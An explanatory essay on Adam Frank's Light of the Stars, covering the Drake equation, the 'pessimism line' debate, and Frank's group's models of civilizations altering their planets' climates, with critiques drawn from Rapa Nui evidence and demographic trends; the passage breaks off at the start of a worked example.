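# Adam Frank's Light of the Stars and the Survival of Technological Civilizations

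## The book's question: has anyone else existed, and how long do civilizations last?

*Light of the Stars* (2018) is a popular science book about climate change by Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester. Frank simulates the birth and death of stars, and he co-founded NPR's science and culture blog, 13.7. He approaches climate change from astronomy, arguing that other technological civilizations have probably existed, that any such civilization changes its planet by using energy, and that humanity is therefore going through something that has happened before. He calls a technological civilization on another planet, at any time in cosmic history, an exo-civilization, though nobody has yet found one.

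The first chapter, "The alien equation", covers the early search for other civilizations, including the astronomer Frank Drake's 1961 equation. "What the robot ambassadors say" follows the probes to Venus and Mars. In 1956 radio astronomers measured a temperature of over 600 degrees Fahrenheit on Venus, and many planetary scientists thought the result was a mistake. Carl Sagan, then a graduate student, worked out that the carbon dioxide in the planet's atmosphere would trap enough heat to explain it, as Adam Becker recounts in an NPR review carried by WFDD. A probe confirmed the heat in 1962. Frank concludes from this, in the interview *Are We Alone?* (Worrall, 2018), that "generic laws of planets" hold on Earth as they do anywhere else.

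"The masks of Earth" covers the Earth's past. The planet has at times been frozen over, free of ice, or almost entirely ocean. Life caused one of the largest changes, when cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen that was poisonous to much of the life of the time. Frank concludes that the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity changes the Earth as a whole, is "neither novel nor unprecedented" (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Toward An Archaeology of Exo-Civilizations*, 2018). "Worlds beyond measure" is about the discovery of planets around other stars. "The final factor" covers how long civilizations last and presents a simple model of a population and its planet. "The awakened worlds" is about what a civilization might become if it survives.

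Kirkus Reviews called the book "one of the best introductions to the genre", and the American Physical Society gave it the Joseph A. Burton Forum Award in 2020, according to Ryan Maher in *The Key Reporter*. Reviewers' doubts were mostly about whether the astronomy and the climate argument belong together.

### The Drake equation and longevity

Drake's equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations that exist in our galaxy now, by multiplying seven factors:

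N = R × fₚ × nₚ × fₗ × fᵢ × fₜ × L

- R is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- fₚ is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- nₚ is how many habitable-zone planets each of those planet-bearing stars has on average. Livio and Silk (2017), in *Where are they?*, define the habitable zone as the region around a star where liquid water can exist on a rocky planet's surface, provided that the atmosphere is thick enough.
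- fₗ is the fraction of those planets on which life starts.
- fᵢ is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
- fₜ is the fraction of planets with intelligent life that go on to produce advanced technology.
- L is longevity, the average time for which a technological civilization lasts.

In 1961 astronomers had a rough value for R and no values for the other terms. They now have good values for fₚ and nₚ as well, but the other four are still guesses.

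The first six factors give the rate at which new civilizations appear. Multiplying that rate by L, their average lifetime, gives the number expected to exist at any one time. Suppose one appears in the galaxy every thousand years. If each lasts 200 years, the expected number is 0.2, and the galaxy usually has none. If each lasts a million years, the expected number is a thousand. So even if life and intelligence are common, whether there are other civilizations to detect can depend on L.

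Frank calls L the "most haunting" factor in *Were There Aliens Before Us?* (2016), an essay for 13.7 that the public radio station WPSU also published. L matters so much to the book because life, intelligence and technology have already appeared on Earth, but how long the technology lasts is still undecided and depends partly on what people do.

### The pessimism line

Nobody can measure L, the average lifetime of a technological civilization, without other civilizations to observe. In *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species* (2015, published in *Astrobiology* in 2016), Frank and the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan avoid this problem by asking how many technological species have ever arisen in the observable universe. A species that lasted a century counts as much as one that lasted a million years, so the answer doesn't depend on L.

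Frank and Sullivan start with 2 × 10²² stars and assume that practically every star has planets (fₚ = 1), with an average of 0.2 in the habitable zone (nₚ = 0.2). That makes 4 × 10²¹ habitable-zone planets. They then combine the three biological and social factors, fₗ, fᵢ and fₜ, into a single unknown probability per planet, p, and multiply it by the number of planets to get the expected number of civilizations.

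In the book, Frank rounds the number of planets to 10²², or ten billion trillion. Leaving out the Earth makes no practical difference to the calculation. If each of the other planets has an independent chance p of producing a civilization, the chance that none of them ever did is (1 − p) raised to the power 10²². This is very close to e raised to minus the expected number of civilizations.

| Chance per planet (p) | Expected number of other civilizations | Chance that there were none |
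|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 1,000 | practically zero |
| 10⁻²² | 1 | 37% |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00000001 | practically 100% |

Frank and Sullivan use the term "pessimism line" for the value at which the answer changes. It equals one divided by the number of planets, or about 10⁻²². For our galaxy alone, which has some 60 billion habitable-zone planets, the line is far higher, at about one in 60 billion.

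In the original paper, Frank and Sullivan mostly quote a different figure, 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, because they set the expected number at 0.01 instead of 1. The mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out that this choice, which they meant to be conservative, has the opposite effect, since it counts some values of p as favourable to other civilizations when they are not. At p = 10⁻²³, which is above their figure, the expected number is only 0.04. Frank uses 10⁻²² in his later writing.

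### Does a low line make others probable?

The line is a threshold for p, and counting planets does not help to find p's actual value. People often confuse the two. Worrall's introduction gives one in ten billion trillion as the chance that there has never been another civilization, and Tobias Mutter, reviewing the book for *Shelf Awareness*, listed the past existence of others among its "solid and sobering conclusions". But 10⁻²² is how small p would have to be for ours to be the only civilization so far. The probability that p is that small could be 1 percent or 60 percent, and the calculation does not determine which.

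Frank himself had encouraged the stronger reading. His essay in *The New York Times* of June 10, 2016 ran under the headline "Yes, There Have Been Aliens". The editors chose the headline, but Frank wrote in the essay that doubting the past existence of an advanced civilization "borders on the irrational".

Two replies appeared within days. In *Fancy Math Can't Make Aliens Real*, published in *The Atlantic*, Andersen (2016) objected that we have only one example of life and do not know how it began. Earth's natural history would look the same whether we were alone or one civilization among trillions. That history is not very encouraging. Simple cells took two billion years to give rise to eukaryotes, the complex cells from which animals and plants descend, and as far as anyone can tell this happened only once. Eyes evolved many times, but intelligence capable of building spaceships also appeared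 only once.

Häggström (2016), in *The New York Times claim about extraterrestrials*, made the same complaint in terms of probability. Frank needed evidence that p is at least 10⁻²² and offered none. For all anyone knew, p might be 0.1, 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Häggström drew on Robin Hanson's idea of a Great Filter, some step that makes lasting, spreading civilizations very unlikely. He listed six candidates: the origin of life, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled bodies, and tool-using animals with big brains. If each has a chance of one in ten thousand, their combined probability is 10⁻²⁴, which is below the 10⁻²² threshold and gives an expected 0.01 civilizations in the observable universe.

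Häggström argues that our existence does not rule out a very small p, because everyone who asks how small p is lives on a planet where life succeeded, however rare such planets are. Observers would find themselves on such a planet whether p were tiny or large.

### Frank's answer

Frank replied to Andersen and the astrophysicist Ethan Siegel, who had written a rebuttal in *Forbes*, in *Were There Aliens Before Us?* He took back the word "irrational". He agreed that the data support only a claim about where the line lies, and that one can rationally argue that p falls below it. He kept his position on three other points.

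Frank denied that combining the factors hides anything. If life, intelligence and technology each have a one-in-a-million chance, p is 10⁻¹⁸, which still leaves 10,000 civilizations. The arithmetic is right, but it does not address Andersen's objection that nobody knows what numbers to put in.

Frank also argued that most self-described pessimists are really optimists. The physicist Brandon Carter had reasoned in 1983 that intelligence requires a series of very improbable "hard steps", because it took nearly as long to appear on Earth as the Sun will last. With ten steps, Carter calculated a chance of 10⁻²⁰ and concluded that we are unique in the visible universe. But if each of 10²² planets had that chance, there would be a hundred civilizations, and with the five steps that Frank says researchers now prefer, there would be a trillion. This is a valid objection to Carter's conclusion, but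 it tells us little about p, since Carter's number rested on assumptions. Frank has since attacked the hard-steps argument directly, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that life and the Earth evolve together, so it is no surprise if intelligence can't appear until billions of years of change have produced oxygen and plate tectonics. If he is right, that removes one reason to believe p is tiny without giving us a reason to believe it is large.

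Last, Frank argued that the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks a civilization arose only once, because the universe has had ten billion trillion chances to produce one. The book repeats this challenge to "the naysayers", and Jeff Foust, reviewing it for *The Space Review*, replied that scientists who believe in other civilizations have to find the evidence for them. Foust's argument is stronger. Frank often says that nature would need a bias against civilizations for us to be alone, but p could be small enough simply because a civilization requires a long series of unlikely steps.

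### Our own existence as evidence

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, dispute the objection that we can learn nothing about p from our existence. Building on work by Daniel Whitmire, they compare our existence to a coin landing heads many times in a row. Even after the tosses are over, we judge whether the coin is fair by asking how likely that run was beforehand. They argue that we should likewise ask how likely the universe was to produce any civilization. If n is the expected number of civilizations active in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. This chance is below 5 percent when n is below 0.051, so Baak and Snoek reject smaller values of n with 95 percent confidence.

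Even if we accept the argument, it does not show that another civilization has probably existed. At n = 0.051 the chance of a second civilization is 2.5 percent, so a universe in which we are alone passes the test. At n = 1 Baak and Snoek put the chance at 42 percent. (The table above implies 63 percent for the same expected number, because it takes the Earth as given and covers all the other planets, while Baak and Snoek assume only that there is at least one civilization somewhere.) They also report a 97.6 percent probability that n is greater than 1. They get this figure by cutting the lowest values from a wide spread of guesses about the Drake factors, taken from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, and they acknowledge that the spread depends strongly on modelling choices.

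The coin comparison is also imperfect because somebody would have been there to see the coin land tails. And if the universe extends far beyond what we can see, civilizations may arise somewhere at almost any value of p, each on a planet where things went well. Baak and Snoek accept that the premise is still in dispute. For now, "others have probably existed" is a reasonable guess about p. Frank's 2016 concession that skeptics must stay "formally agnostic" was better supported than his 2018 claim to Worrall that there have "probably overwhelmingly" been civilizations before us.

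### Cosmic teenagers

The book proceeds on that guess. Its central image comes from Sagan, who described humanity as "cosmic teenagers," a young species with a lot of power and little practice in using it. Frank treats climate change as our coming of age. He told Worrall that any young civilization like ours will trigger something similar on its own planet. A twelve-year-old at least knows that adolescence is coming, he said, while we have been arguing about whether ours is happening. On his website, he adds that teenagers need a more experienced model to follow.

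We have no such model to watch, so Frank proposes to work out the possible histories. This requires a higher p than the pessimism line does. Frank and Sullivan wanted at least 100 civilizations, and preferably 1,000, to treat them as a statistical sample with a meaningful average lifetime. With 10²² planets, p would have to be at least 10⁻²⁰, and preferably 10⁻¹⁹. In an earlier paper, *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013), they calculated that a chance of one in a million billion per planet would be enough for 1,000 such species in our local region of the universe alone.

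Some reviewers questioned the need to study other civilizations. Lightman (2018), in *An Astrophysical Approach to Our Environmental Crisis*, thought the case for protecting the Earth is the same whether or not anyone else has lived, and Foust asked why Frank did not model our own world, which we know far better. Frank's reason is that a single history cannot give an average. He wants to simulate many planets at different distances from their stars, with civilizations that burn fuel or use wind, tides, sunlight or nuclear power, and see which last. A planet near the hot inner edge of its habitable zone might tip into runaway warming before its inhabitants had developed far, while another civilization might live on low-impact energy for millions of years. Enough simulations would give an estimate of L.

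## The 2018 model of a civilization and its planet

Frank made a first attempt at such simulations with Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback, a computational scientist at Rochester, Marina Alberti, an urban ecologist at the University of Washington, and Axel Kleidon of the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry. The book draws on their study, *The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018), which models a population that uses its planet's resources to run a technological civilization and tracks what happens to the population and the planet. In *How do aliens solve climate change?*, Frank (2018) asks the question behind the work: "Does anyone across the cosmos ever make it?"

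### Two quantities that change each other

A dynamical system is a set of quantities together with rules for how fast each one changes, given the present values of all of them. From any starting point, you can use these rules to calculate the path the system will follow, called a trajectory. Some trajectories end in a steady state, where the quantities stop changing. A steady state is stable if the system returns to it after a small push, and unstable if the push sends the system further away.

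In the standard predator-prey example, foxes eat rabbits and multiply, rabbits become scarce, foxes starve, and the rabbits recover. In *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective*, Frank and Sullivan had proposed studying a civilization and its planet in a similar way, and sketched two trajectories. In one, new sources of energy let the population grow quickly, and the planet's condition worsens until the population can no longer maintain its own systems and collapses. In the other, a smaller population reaches a high level of technology before the damage becomes that severe.

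The 2018 paper turned the sketch into calculations. In *Alien Anthropocene*, an interview with Scientific American, Frank explained that the model has one equation for the population and one for the planet, linked by carrying capacity. The population uses resources to grow, but using them degrades the planet, which can then support fewer people. Frank and colleagues worked through three versions. The first has a single resource, the second has two resources that harm the planet to different degrees, and the third adds runaway effects, in which damage to the planet causes more damage.

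The following pair of equations is a simplified illustration with the same ingredients, not a copy of the paper's own:

dN/dt = (a + b) × N × (1 − N/K − D)

dD/dt = cN − sD + qD²

- N is the population, and dN/dt is how much it changes per year.
- a is the yearly growth rate without the resource, and b is the extra growth that the resource makes possible.
- K is the carrying capacity of the undamaged planet.
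- D is the damage to the planet, on a scale where 0 is the untouched state and 1 is a planet that can support nobody. dD/dt is its change per year.
- c is the damage that each person adds per year by using the resource.
- s is the fraction of the damage that the planet repairs each year.
- q is the strength of the runaway effect.

While the population is small and the planet undamaged, N grows at a rate of a + b. Growth stops when N reaches K × (1 − D), so damage of 0.4 cuts the carrying capacity by 40 percent. In the second equation, people add damage, the planet repairs some of it, and the last term adds damage caused by earlier damage. On Earth, melting ice has this effect because it exposes darker ground or water, which absorbs more sunlight. A switch from oil to solar power would lower c.

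Without the runaway term, the population settles at K/(1 + F), where F = cK/s. F is the damage that a population of size K would eventually cause if it stayed that large. A low F means the planet can repair most of the damage a population of size K does.

### The outcomes

*Alien apocalypse*, the University of Rochester's announcement of the study, lists four outcomes. *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (Savitch, Frank and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with a real climate model, groups the 2018 results into three classes: smooth entries into a steady state, booms followed by a die-off, and collapses. The counts differ only because the university splits collapse in two, according to whether the civilization changed its energy source first.

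In a die-off, the population and the planet's temperature rise quickly, the population exceeds what the planet can support in the long run, and many people die before it levels off. Frank wrote that as much as 70 percent of the population died in many of the models, according to Vice's *Did Alien Civilizations Survive Climate Change?* He told Scientific American about trajectories in which 90 percent died. Both times he doubted that a complex technological civilization could survive such losses, so the civilization may end even if the species reaches a steady state.

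The illustration can produce either figure. If people multiply much faster than damage builds up, the population gets close to K before the damage has much effect, then sinks to K/(1 + F). The loss is about 70 percent if F is 2.3 and 90 percent if F is 9.

In the second outcome, which Frank calls a soft landing, the population and the temperature rise and then settle without a catastrophe. According to the University of Rochester, this happens in the models when the population recognizes the harm it is doing and switches from a high-impact resource, such as oil, to a low-impact one, such as solar energy. In the illustration, a civilization that lowers F from 9 to 0.1 early enough can keep 91 percent of K indefinitely, instead of 10 percent.

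The third is collapse without a switch. The population peaks and then falls towards zero, though the university adds that it isn't clear whether the species dies out. Frank attributes these cases to planets that are too sensitive to withstand rapid growth. In the illustration, the runaway term produces this. If q is twice s, the planet repairs damage faster than the runaway term adds it only while D is below 0.5. Above that, the damage keeps growing even if nobody is left to add to it. On such a planet, a civilization whose F stays above about 0.17 has no steady state in which anyone is alive.

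In the fourth outcome, the civilization does switch. Conditions level off for a while, but the population then collapses anyway. Frank called this the most frightening scenario because a civilization could do the right thing and still fail if it had waited too long.

### Why a late switch fails

A switch reduces the damage that people do from then on, but the earlier damage remains. Whether the planet recovers depends on how much it has changed.

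On the same sensitive planet, with q twice s, a switch that brings F down to 0.1 produces two steady states. One is stable, with damage of 0.11 and a population at 89 percent of K. The other is unstable, with damage of 0.44. If the civilization switches when the damage is 0.3, the damage slowly falls to 0.11. If it waits until the damage is above 0.5, even switching to energy with no impact is too late, because the runaway alone exceeds the repairs. Between these levels, the small remaining impact of the cleaner resource can be enough to cause runaway damage.

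Popular Science's *Could astrobiology research convince us to fight climate change?* describes the graph of this collapse as looking like a soft landing for a long time. This happens because repair and runaway almost cancel out near the tipping point. Suppose the planet repairs 1 percent of its damage a year, and the civilization switches to perfectly clean energy when D is 0.505, just past the tipping point of 0.5. The damage takes about 220 years to reach 0.55. In that time the carrying capacity falls only from 49.5 to 45 percent of K, too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. About 170 years later, the damage reaches 1 and the planet can support nobody.

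Whether a switch is late depends on where the tipping point is, and a civilization could pass that point without any visible sign. Frank told Scientific American that it is unclear what and where Earth's tipping points are, or how close we are to them. The model gives a reason to switch early, but it can't be used to set a date for the switch.

### Easter Island as a template

Frank's group took the idea partly from Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, in the Pacific. Researchers had long used the island as a miniature planet because it is small and remote. According to a 2018 University of Rochester account, people began to settle it between 400 and 700 AD, and the population peaked at 10,000 sometime between 1200 and 1500. By the 18th century, the islanders had used up their resources and only about 2,000 were left.

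Others had already put this story into equations. In 1998 Brander and Taylor, in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, treated people as the predator and the island's resources as the prey. With parameter values they considered plausible, the population and the resources cycled through "feast and famine". If the resource grew back faster, as it might have elsewhere in Polynesia, the cycles nearly disappeared. *Mathematical Model of Easter Island Society Collapse* (2010) made the carrying capacity change along with the population, and found that collapse depended on the combination of how well the islanders could exploit their resources, mainly palm trees, and how quickly those resources grew back. Frank's model applies the same arrangement to whole planets.

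Two studies from 2024 indicate that the collapse never happened. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (*Nature*) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. A population crash reduces genetic variety, and the loss is detectable in the survivors' descendants. The researchers compared the genomes with simulations of different population histories and rejected a severe crash in the 1600s. Davis and colleagues (*Science Advances*) used satellite images and machine learning to map the island's rock gardens, where people covered the soil with stones to keep it moist and fertile. The gardens covered less than one square kilometre, against earlier estimates of four to 21, and could not have fed the large populations assumed in the collapse story. A more likely maximum is about 3,000 people, roughly the number of islanders Europeans found there.

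Genomic evidence can rule out a sudden crash more reliably than a mild decline, and the garden estimate depends on assumptions about yields and other foods. But the two methods are independent, and together they make a population fall from 10,000 to 2,000 unlikely. The documented disaster came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and the diseases that followed killed or removed most of the islanders.

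The model loses its best-known human example, which leaves much less reason to think that its equations describe something societies actually do. The island is even something of a counterexample, because its people lost their palm forest but went on feeding themselves by gardening among stones. In the terms of the illustration, the damage rose, but the carrying capacity fell much less than it should have because people adapted. In Frank's account of his planets, the only adaptation is a change of resource.

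Doubts about Rapa Nui don't affect the model's mathematics. Any population that grows faster than the harm from its growth appears can exceed what its environment will support, whether or not this happened on the island. The physics of the planet is also unaffected, since carbon dioxide warms the Earth regardless of what happened to the island's palms. But Rapa Nui can no longer serve as evidence of how a human population responds once the damage arrives.

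### Does more energy mean more births?

Frank's group assumes that harvesting resources helps a population grow. This assumption fits the first part of the industrial era, when energy use and population rose together, but it has fitted badly since the 1960s. World population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in that decade and has since fallen below 1 percent, while energy use has more than tripled. People in countries that use a lot of energy per person now tend to have few children.

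Savitch and colleagues concede that it may be unreasonable to expect birth rates to keep rising over many generations. They answer that using energy might also prevent some deaths from a changing climate, which would affect the population similarly. When they set the birth benefit to zero, the population still boomed and then declined if the climate responded strongly to emissions. With the benefit, the population peaked earlier and higher and collapsed faster.

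The same is true of the illustration, where neither a nor b appears in F. Without the extra births, the population grows more slowly but settles at the same level. But this is only a partial answer, because the underlying growth rate stays positive until the planet's limits stop it. People have been choosing smaller families long before reaching any such limit, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak later this century. A population that stops growing by choice might never overshoot.

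It might also do so with fewer people, each using more. Energy use has grown faster than population since the 1960s, so c, which the illustration treats as fixed until a switch, has been changing too. The objection therefore defeats the idea that births drive the process, but the feedback could still occur without them. A better model would track consumption per person separately from population, so that a civilization could become richer without becoming larger.

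### Does the frequency of an outcome mean anything?

Vice reports that die-off was the most common result. But how often each outcome appears depends on the values Frank's group chose for how sensitive the planet is, how soon the population reacts, and how quickly it changes resources. There will be many more collapses if half the simulated planets are fragile than if a tenth are. The runs don't show how many real planets are fragile, so they can't be used to forecast that most civilizations lose most of their people.

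Other models of this kind have the same problem. *Deforestation and world population sustainability* (2020) gives our civilization less than a 10 percent chance of surviving, even in its most optimistic case. The calculation assumes constant rates of population growth and deforestation. The paper calls this a rough approximation, and population growth has been slowing for decades.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years, with civilizations that can collapse and recover repeatedly. They find that a civilization is technologically active for 38 to 100 percent of its lifespan, depending on the future. They acknowledge that their values for how deep a collapse goes and how well a society recovers do not come from observation. In two futures, they set both resource depletion and outside hazards to zero,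 which makes collapse impossible.

The results also depend on the form of the equations. Lopes and Fontanari (2018), in *Influence of technological progress and renewability on the sustainability of ecosystem engineers*, replaced the predator and prey with a population that alters its own habitat and whose carrying capacity depends on the number of usable habitats. With resources that regenerate slowly, they too found cycles of prosperity and collapse. But when they made the population more efficient at exploiting the resources, the cycles gave way to a stable balance. They take this as support for the view that technological progress may avoid collapse, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson many readers draw from Frank.

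Frank replies that simple models have a more modest purpose. He told Scientific American that his group wants to learn what kinds of trajectory are possible and what separates the successful ones from the rest, without claiming that any particular planet must follow any particular history. He was glad to find sustainable steady states at all, since "it could've turned out that they didn't exist". He compared the work to that on the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and found in 2012. He argued that physics provides "guardrails" even without any aliens to observe, because we have studied the climates of several planets and any civilization has to transform energy on a planet's surface.

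This is a good defence of using the models to find out what matters. The equations show why a late switch can fail, even if the frequency of such failures is unknown. Blanco and colleagues use their simulations this way when they vary the inputs and find that the rate of resource depletion and the share of resources recovered after a collapse have the most influence.

The comparison with the Higgs boson is weaker. Physicists predicted the particle from a well-tested theory, but there is no comparable theory of how societies react to a failing planet, so the guardrails apply only to the planet's side of the model. Frank also told the magazine that his group looks at the "average properties" of successful and unsuccessful trajectories, and that he hopes to estimate L this way. Such an average depends on how common each kind of planet and civilization is, so the chosen parameters matter here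 too. More runs won't help unless astronomers can measure how common each kind of planet is, and nobody has a way to measure this for civilizations.

Frank described the 2018 equations as a starting point. He told Popular Science that the next step was to put in "a real, honest to god climate model" and to vary the planets' atmospheres too.

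## The Anthropocene as something that happens to planets

In 2021, Frank's group added a climate model and used it to ask whether an Anthropocene is a normal stage in the history of any planet that produces a technological civilization. The answer depends a good deal on the meaning of "Anthropocene," which people use in three ways.

### Three meanings of "Anthropocene"

In geology, the Anthropocene is a proposed epoch that would follow the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago. An epoch needs a boundary that geologists can find in layers of rock or sediment around the world. A working group proposed 1952 as the starting date, with plutonium from nuclear tests as a main marker and mud from Crawford Lake in Canada as the reference. In March 2024 the responsible subcommission voted 12 to 4 against the proposal, with two abstentions, according to the Botanical Institute of Barcelona (IBB-CSIC,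 2024). The International Union of Geological Sciences (2024) approved the result on March 20.

Several of those who voted no would rather call the Anthropocene an event, like the rise of oxygen in the ancient atmosphere, because an event needs no single starting date. The dispute over how the subcommission ran the vote has continued, and in October 2026 four scholars called for an independent review, as Avi Blizovsky (2026) reported on the Israeli science site Hayadan. The decision stands.

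In 2018 Frank and Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, asked what trace an earlier industrial civilization would leave in rock, an idea they named the Silurian hypothesis. They concluded that after many millions of years the only trace might be a thin layer with unusual chemistry, which would be hard to distinguish from one left by a natural episode of rapid warming.

The word also refers to the present human impact on the Earth, which was not in dispute in the vote. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (Frank, Alberti and Kleidon, 2017) notes that people have taken over more than half of the planet's land surface. Human activity also moves about 8 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, compared with 1.1 million tonnes moved by natural processes.

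Frank uses "Anthropocene" to mean a transition that could happen on any planet, and his group has defined it in two ways. In 2017, they defined it as the period when a technological species begins to dominate its planet in a way it probably can't sustain. In the 2021 paper, Savitch and colleagues count only changes to the planet that cut short the civilization's population growth. It is much easier to show that every large civilization alters its planet than to show that the alteration always harms the civilization.

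### The argument from energy and waste

Frank's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A technological civilization needs energy.
2. Using energy produces waste.
3. At the scale of a planet, the waste alters the planet.
4. Therefore every energy-intensive civilization goes through an anthropocene.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since building, moving and computing all take energy. The second rests on the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that no process turns heat entirely into useful work. "You can't use energy without causing different kinds of waste," Frank said in the University of Rochester's announcement of the 2017 paper. But only waste heat is unavoidable, since carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel and a civilization with another energy source need not produce much of it.

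The third premise depends on how much energy a civilization uses. A village's cooking fires produce heat and carbon dioxide without changing the climate, so "energy-intensive" has to mean "using enough energy to alter the planet". With that definition, the conclusion follows almost automatically. It is still an open question how many civilizations become energy-intensive in that sense, and how badly the change affects them.

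### Five classes of planet

The 2017 paper puts this transition at the end of a longer sequence. It sorts planets by how they generate free energy, the energy that can do work. Sunlight drives winds and rain, which cause chemical changes such as the weathering of rock, and living things capture more of the sunlight directly. Each step adds another way to keep the planet out of equilibrium, the state in which nothing further would happen.

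| Class | Description | Example | Chemical free energy (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No atmosphere | Mercury, the Moon | 0 |
| II | An atmosphere but no life | Venus, Mars | 28 |
| III | A "thin" biosphere that does not alter the planet much | Earth before oxygen built up | 29 |
| IV | A "thick" biosphere that affects every other system | Earth before industry | about 280 |
| Hybrid | A thick biosphere and an unsustainable civilization | Earth today | about 300 |
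| V | A civilization that sustains itself and its biosphere | None known | about 330 to 660 |

The figures are rough. The Class II value is what non-living processes contribute on the present Earth. For Class III, the paper's table lists life's contribution as 1.1 terawatts but describes this as 5 percent of today's value, which would be more than 10 terawatts. Even at the higher figure, life would contribute less than rain and rivers do.

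Frank and colleagues call the Earth a hybrid, on its way from Class IV to Class V, though the university's announcement lists it as Class IV. They give two examples of what a Class V civilization might do, both in the Sahara. Covering the desert with solar panels would yield about 360 terawatts, some 16 times the energy people use now. Planting it would store 27 terawatts in plant matter, while desalinating enough seawater to irrigate it would take 1.3 to 5 terawatts.

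The better-known way to rank civilizations is by how much energy they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed this in 1964 to help with searches for radio signals. In his scheme, a Type I civilization uses about as much energy as humanity did then, a Type II uses the whole output of a star, and a Type III uses that of a galaxy. Later writers redefined Type I as using all the sunlight that reaches a planet, and on that scale the Earth scores about 0.7.

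Frank's group objects that Kardashev's scale treats a planet as a supply of energy and ignores how using that energy affects the planet. Under their scheme, a civilization that doubles its energy use while wrecking its biosphere gets no closer to Class V. This makes their scheme more useful for studying survival, though Kardashev's scale is still better for its original purpose of judging which civilizations a telescope could detect.

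The scheme does not show that Class V planets exist. The 2017 paper says there have likely been many, but that it isn't clear whether any long-term version of our kind of civilization is possible. Frank told the university, "We're starting off by assuming there have been Class V planets." The pessimism line can't support that assumption, because it concerns whether technological species arise, not whether they last. The paper also leaves nuclear power out of its calculations, so it can't show that a civilization needs solar energy to last.

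### Joining a population to a climate

Savitch and colleagues replaced the abstract planet of the 2018 models with an energy balance model. This calculates temperature in bands of latitude from the sunlight that each band absorbs, the heat it radiates, and the heat that moves between bands. They averaged the bands into one global temperature and joined it to a population with four equations:

R₊ = R₀ × (1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP)

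R₋ = R₀ × ((T − T₀)/ΔT)²

dN/dt = min[N × R₊, R₀ × (Nₘₐₓ − N)] − N × R₋

dP/dt = C × N

- N is the population, and Nₘₐₓ is the carrying capacity, set at 20 billion in the main set of runs.
- P is the carbon dioxide in the air, and T is the global temperature. P₀ and T₀ are their starting values.
- R₀ is the population's growth rate before industry.
- R₊ is the growth rate with the help of energy. It rises with carbon dioxide, which stands in for the level of technology.
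- R₋ is the extra death rate caused by warming.
- ΔP is the rise in carbon dioxide at which the growth rate has doubled, set at 30 parts per million (ppm).
- ΔT is the civilization's tolerance, the warming at which the extra deaths cancel the original growth rate. The standard value is 5 K (one kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius).
- C is how much carbon dioxide each person adds per year.
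- "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets. It stops growth as the population approaches Nₘₐₓ.

People burn fuel, which lets the population grow faster and adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. The climate model calculates the resulting warming. Warming kills people, and deaths rise with its square, so 1 K does little harm but 10 K does a hundred times as much.

To calibrate the model, Savitch and colleagues started it in 1820 with 1.29 billion people and 284 ppm of carbon dioxide. They adjusted the starting death rate until the population curve matched the historical one, and adjusted C until the temperature curve did. The close fit is a weak test of the model, because both curves mostly rise and the group tuned a parameter for each.

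The model may also produce this match for the wrong reason. With today's roughly 8.2 billion people and 425 ppm of CO₂, and the same assumed carrying capacity of 20 billion, the first equation gives a growth rate of 5.7 times R₀, but the cap in the third allows only 1.4 times R₀. So in the model, growth has slowed because the planet is filling up, whereas in reality people have been choosing smaller families.

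### What happens on other planets

Savitch and colleagues then varied the planet's distance from its star and its initial carbon dioxide. The outcome depends mostly on a ratio they call γ (gamma), which is the time the population needs to grow substantially divided by the time a population at carrying capacity would need to warm the planet by ΔT. When γ is well above 1, the planet warms by ΔT before the population gets near carrying capacity. Their best fit for the Earth is 1.94.

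| Distance from the star (Earth = 1) | Starting carbon dioxide | γ | Peak population, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | about 9 ppm | 181 | about 0.1% |
| 1.029 | about 5,500 ppm | 0.25 | 89% |
| 1.06 | about 24,000 ppm | 0.09 | over 98% |

A planet farther from its star needs more carbon dioxide to stay warm. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so another 10 ppm warms a planet considerably if it started with 9 ppm, but hardly at all if it started with 24,000. The civilization on the innermost planet in the table ruins its climate with about 20 million people, while the one on the outermost fills its planet before ruining the climate. In another run, with the planet 2 percent farther out than Earth, the population peaked at 10.5 billion and fell by half over the next two centuries.

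The group then varied distance and starting temperature together across the habitable zone. On most of the planets they kept, climate change cut growth short. The population usually fell by a fifth within a few centuries of its peak, and on the hotter inner planets this could take only decades. A higher tolerance helped, but even at 10 K, where the fall took 384 years on average, it took less than 200 years in 22 percent of the runs.

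The "most" result depends partly on which planets Savitch and colleagues kept. They excluded those with more than about 5,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, on the grounds that complex animals could not live there. The excluded planets are the ones whose civilizations would escape a climate-driven decline. The paper also cites a limit ten times higher for animal life in general, which would include the 24,000 ppm planet, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether such limits apply to life elsewhere. As with the 2018 runs, the results are shares of a grid of simulated planets, not of real ones.

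### How much of the decline is built in

A worked example shows how the equations behave once the population is near its carrying capacity. The figures are calculated from the paper's equation 12, a rescaled version of the third equation above, not quoted from the paper's results.

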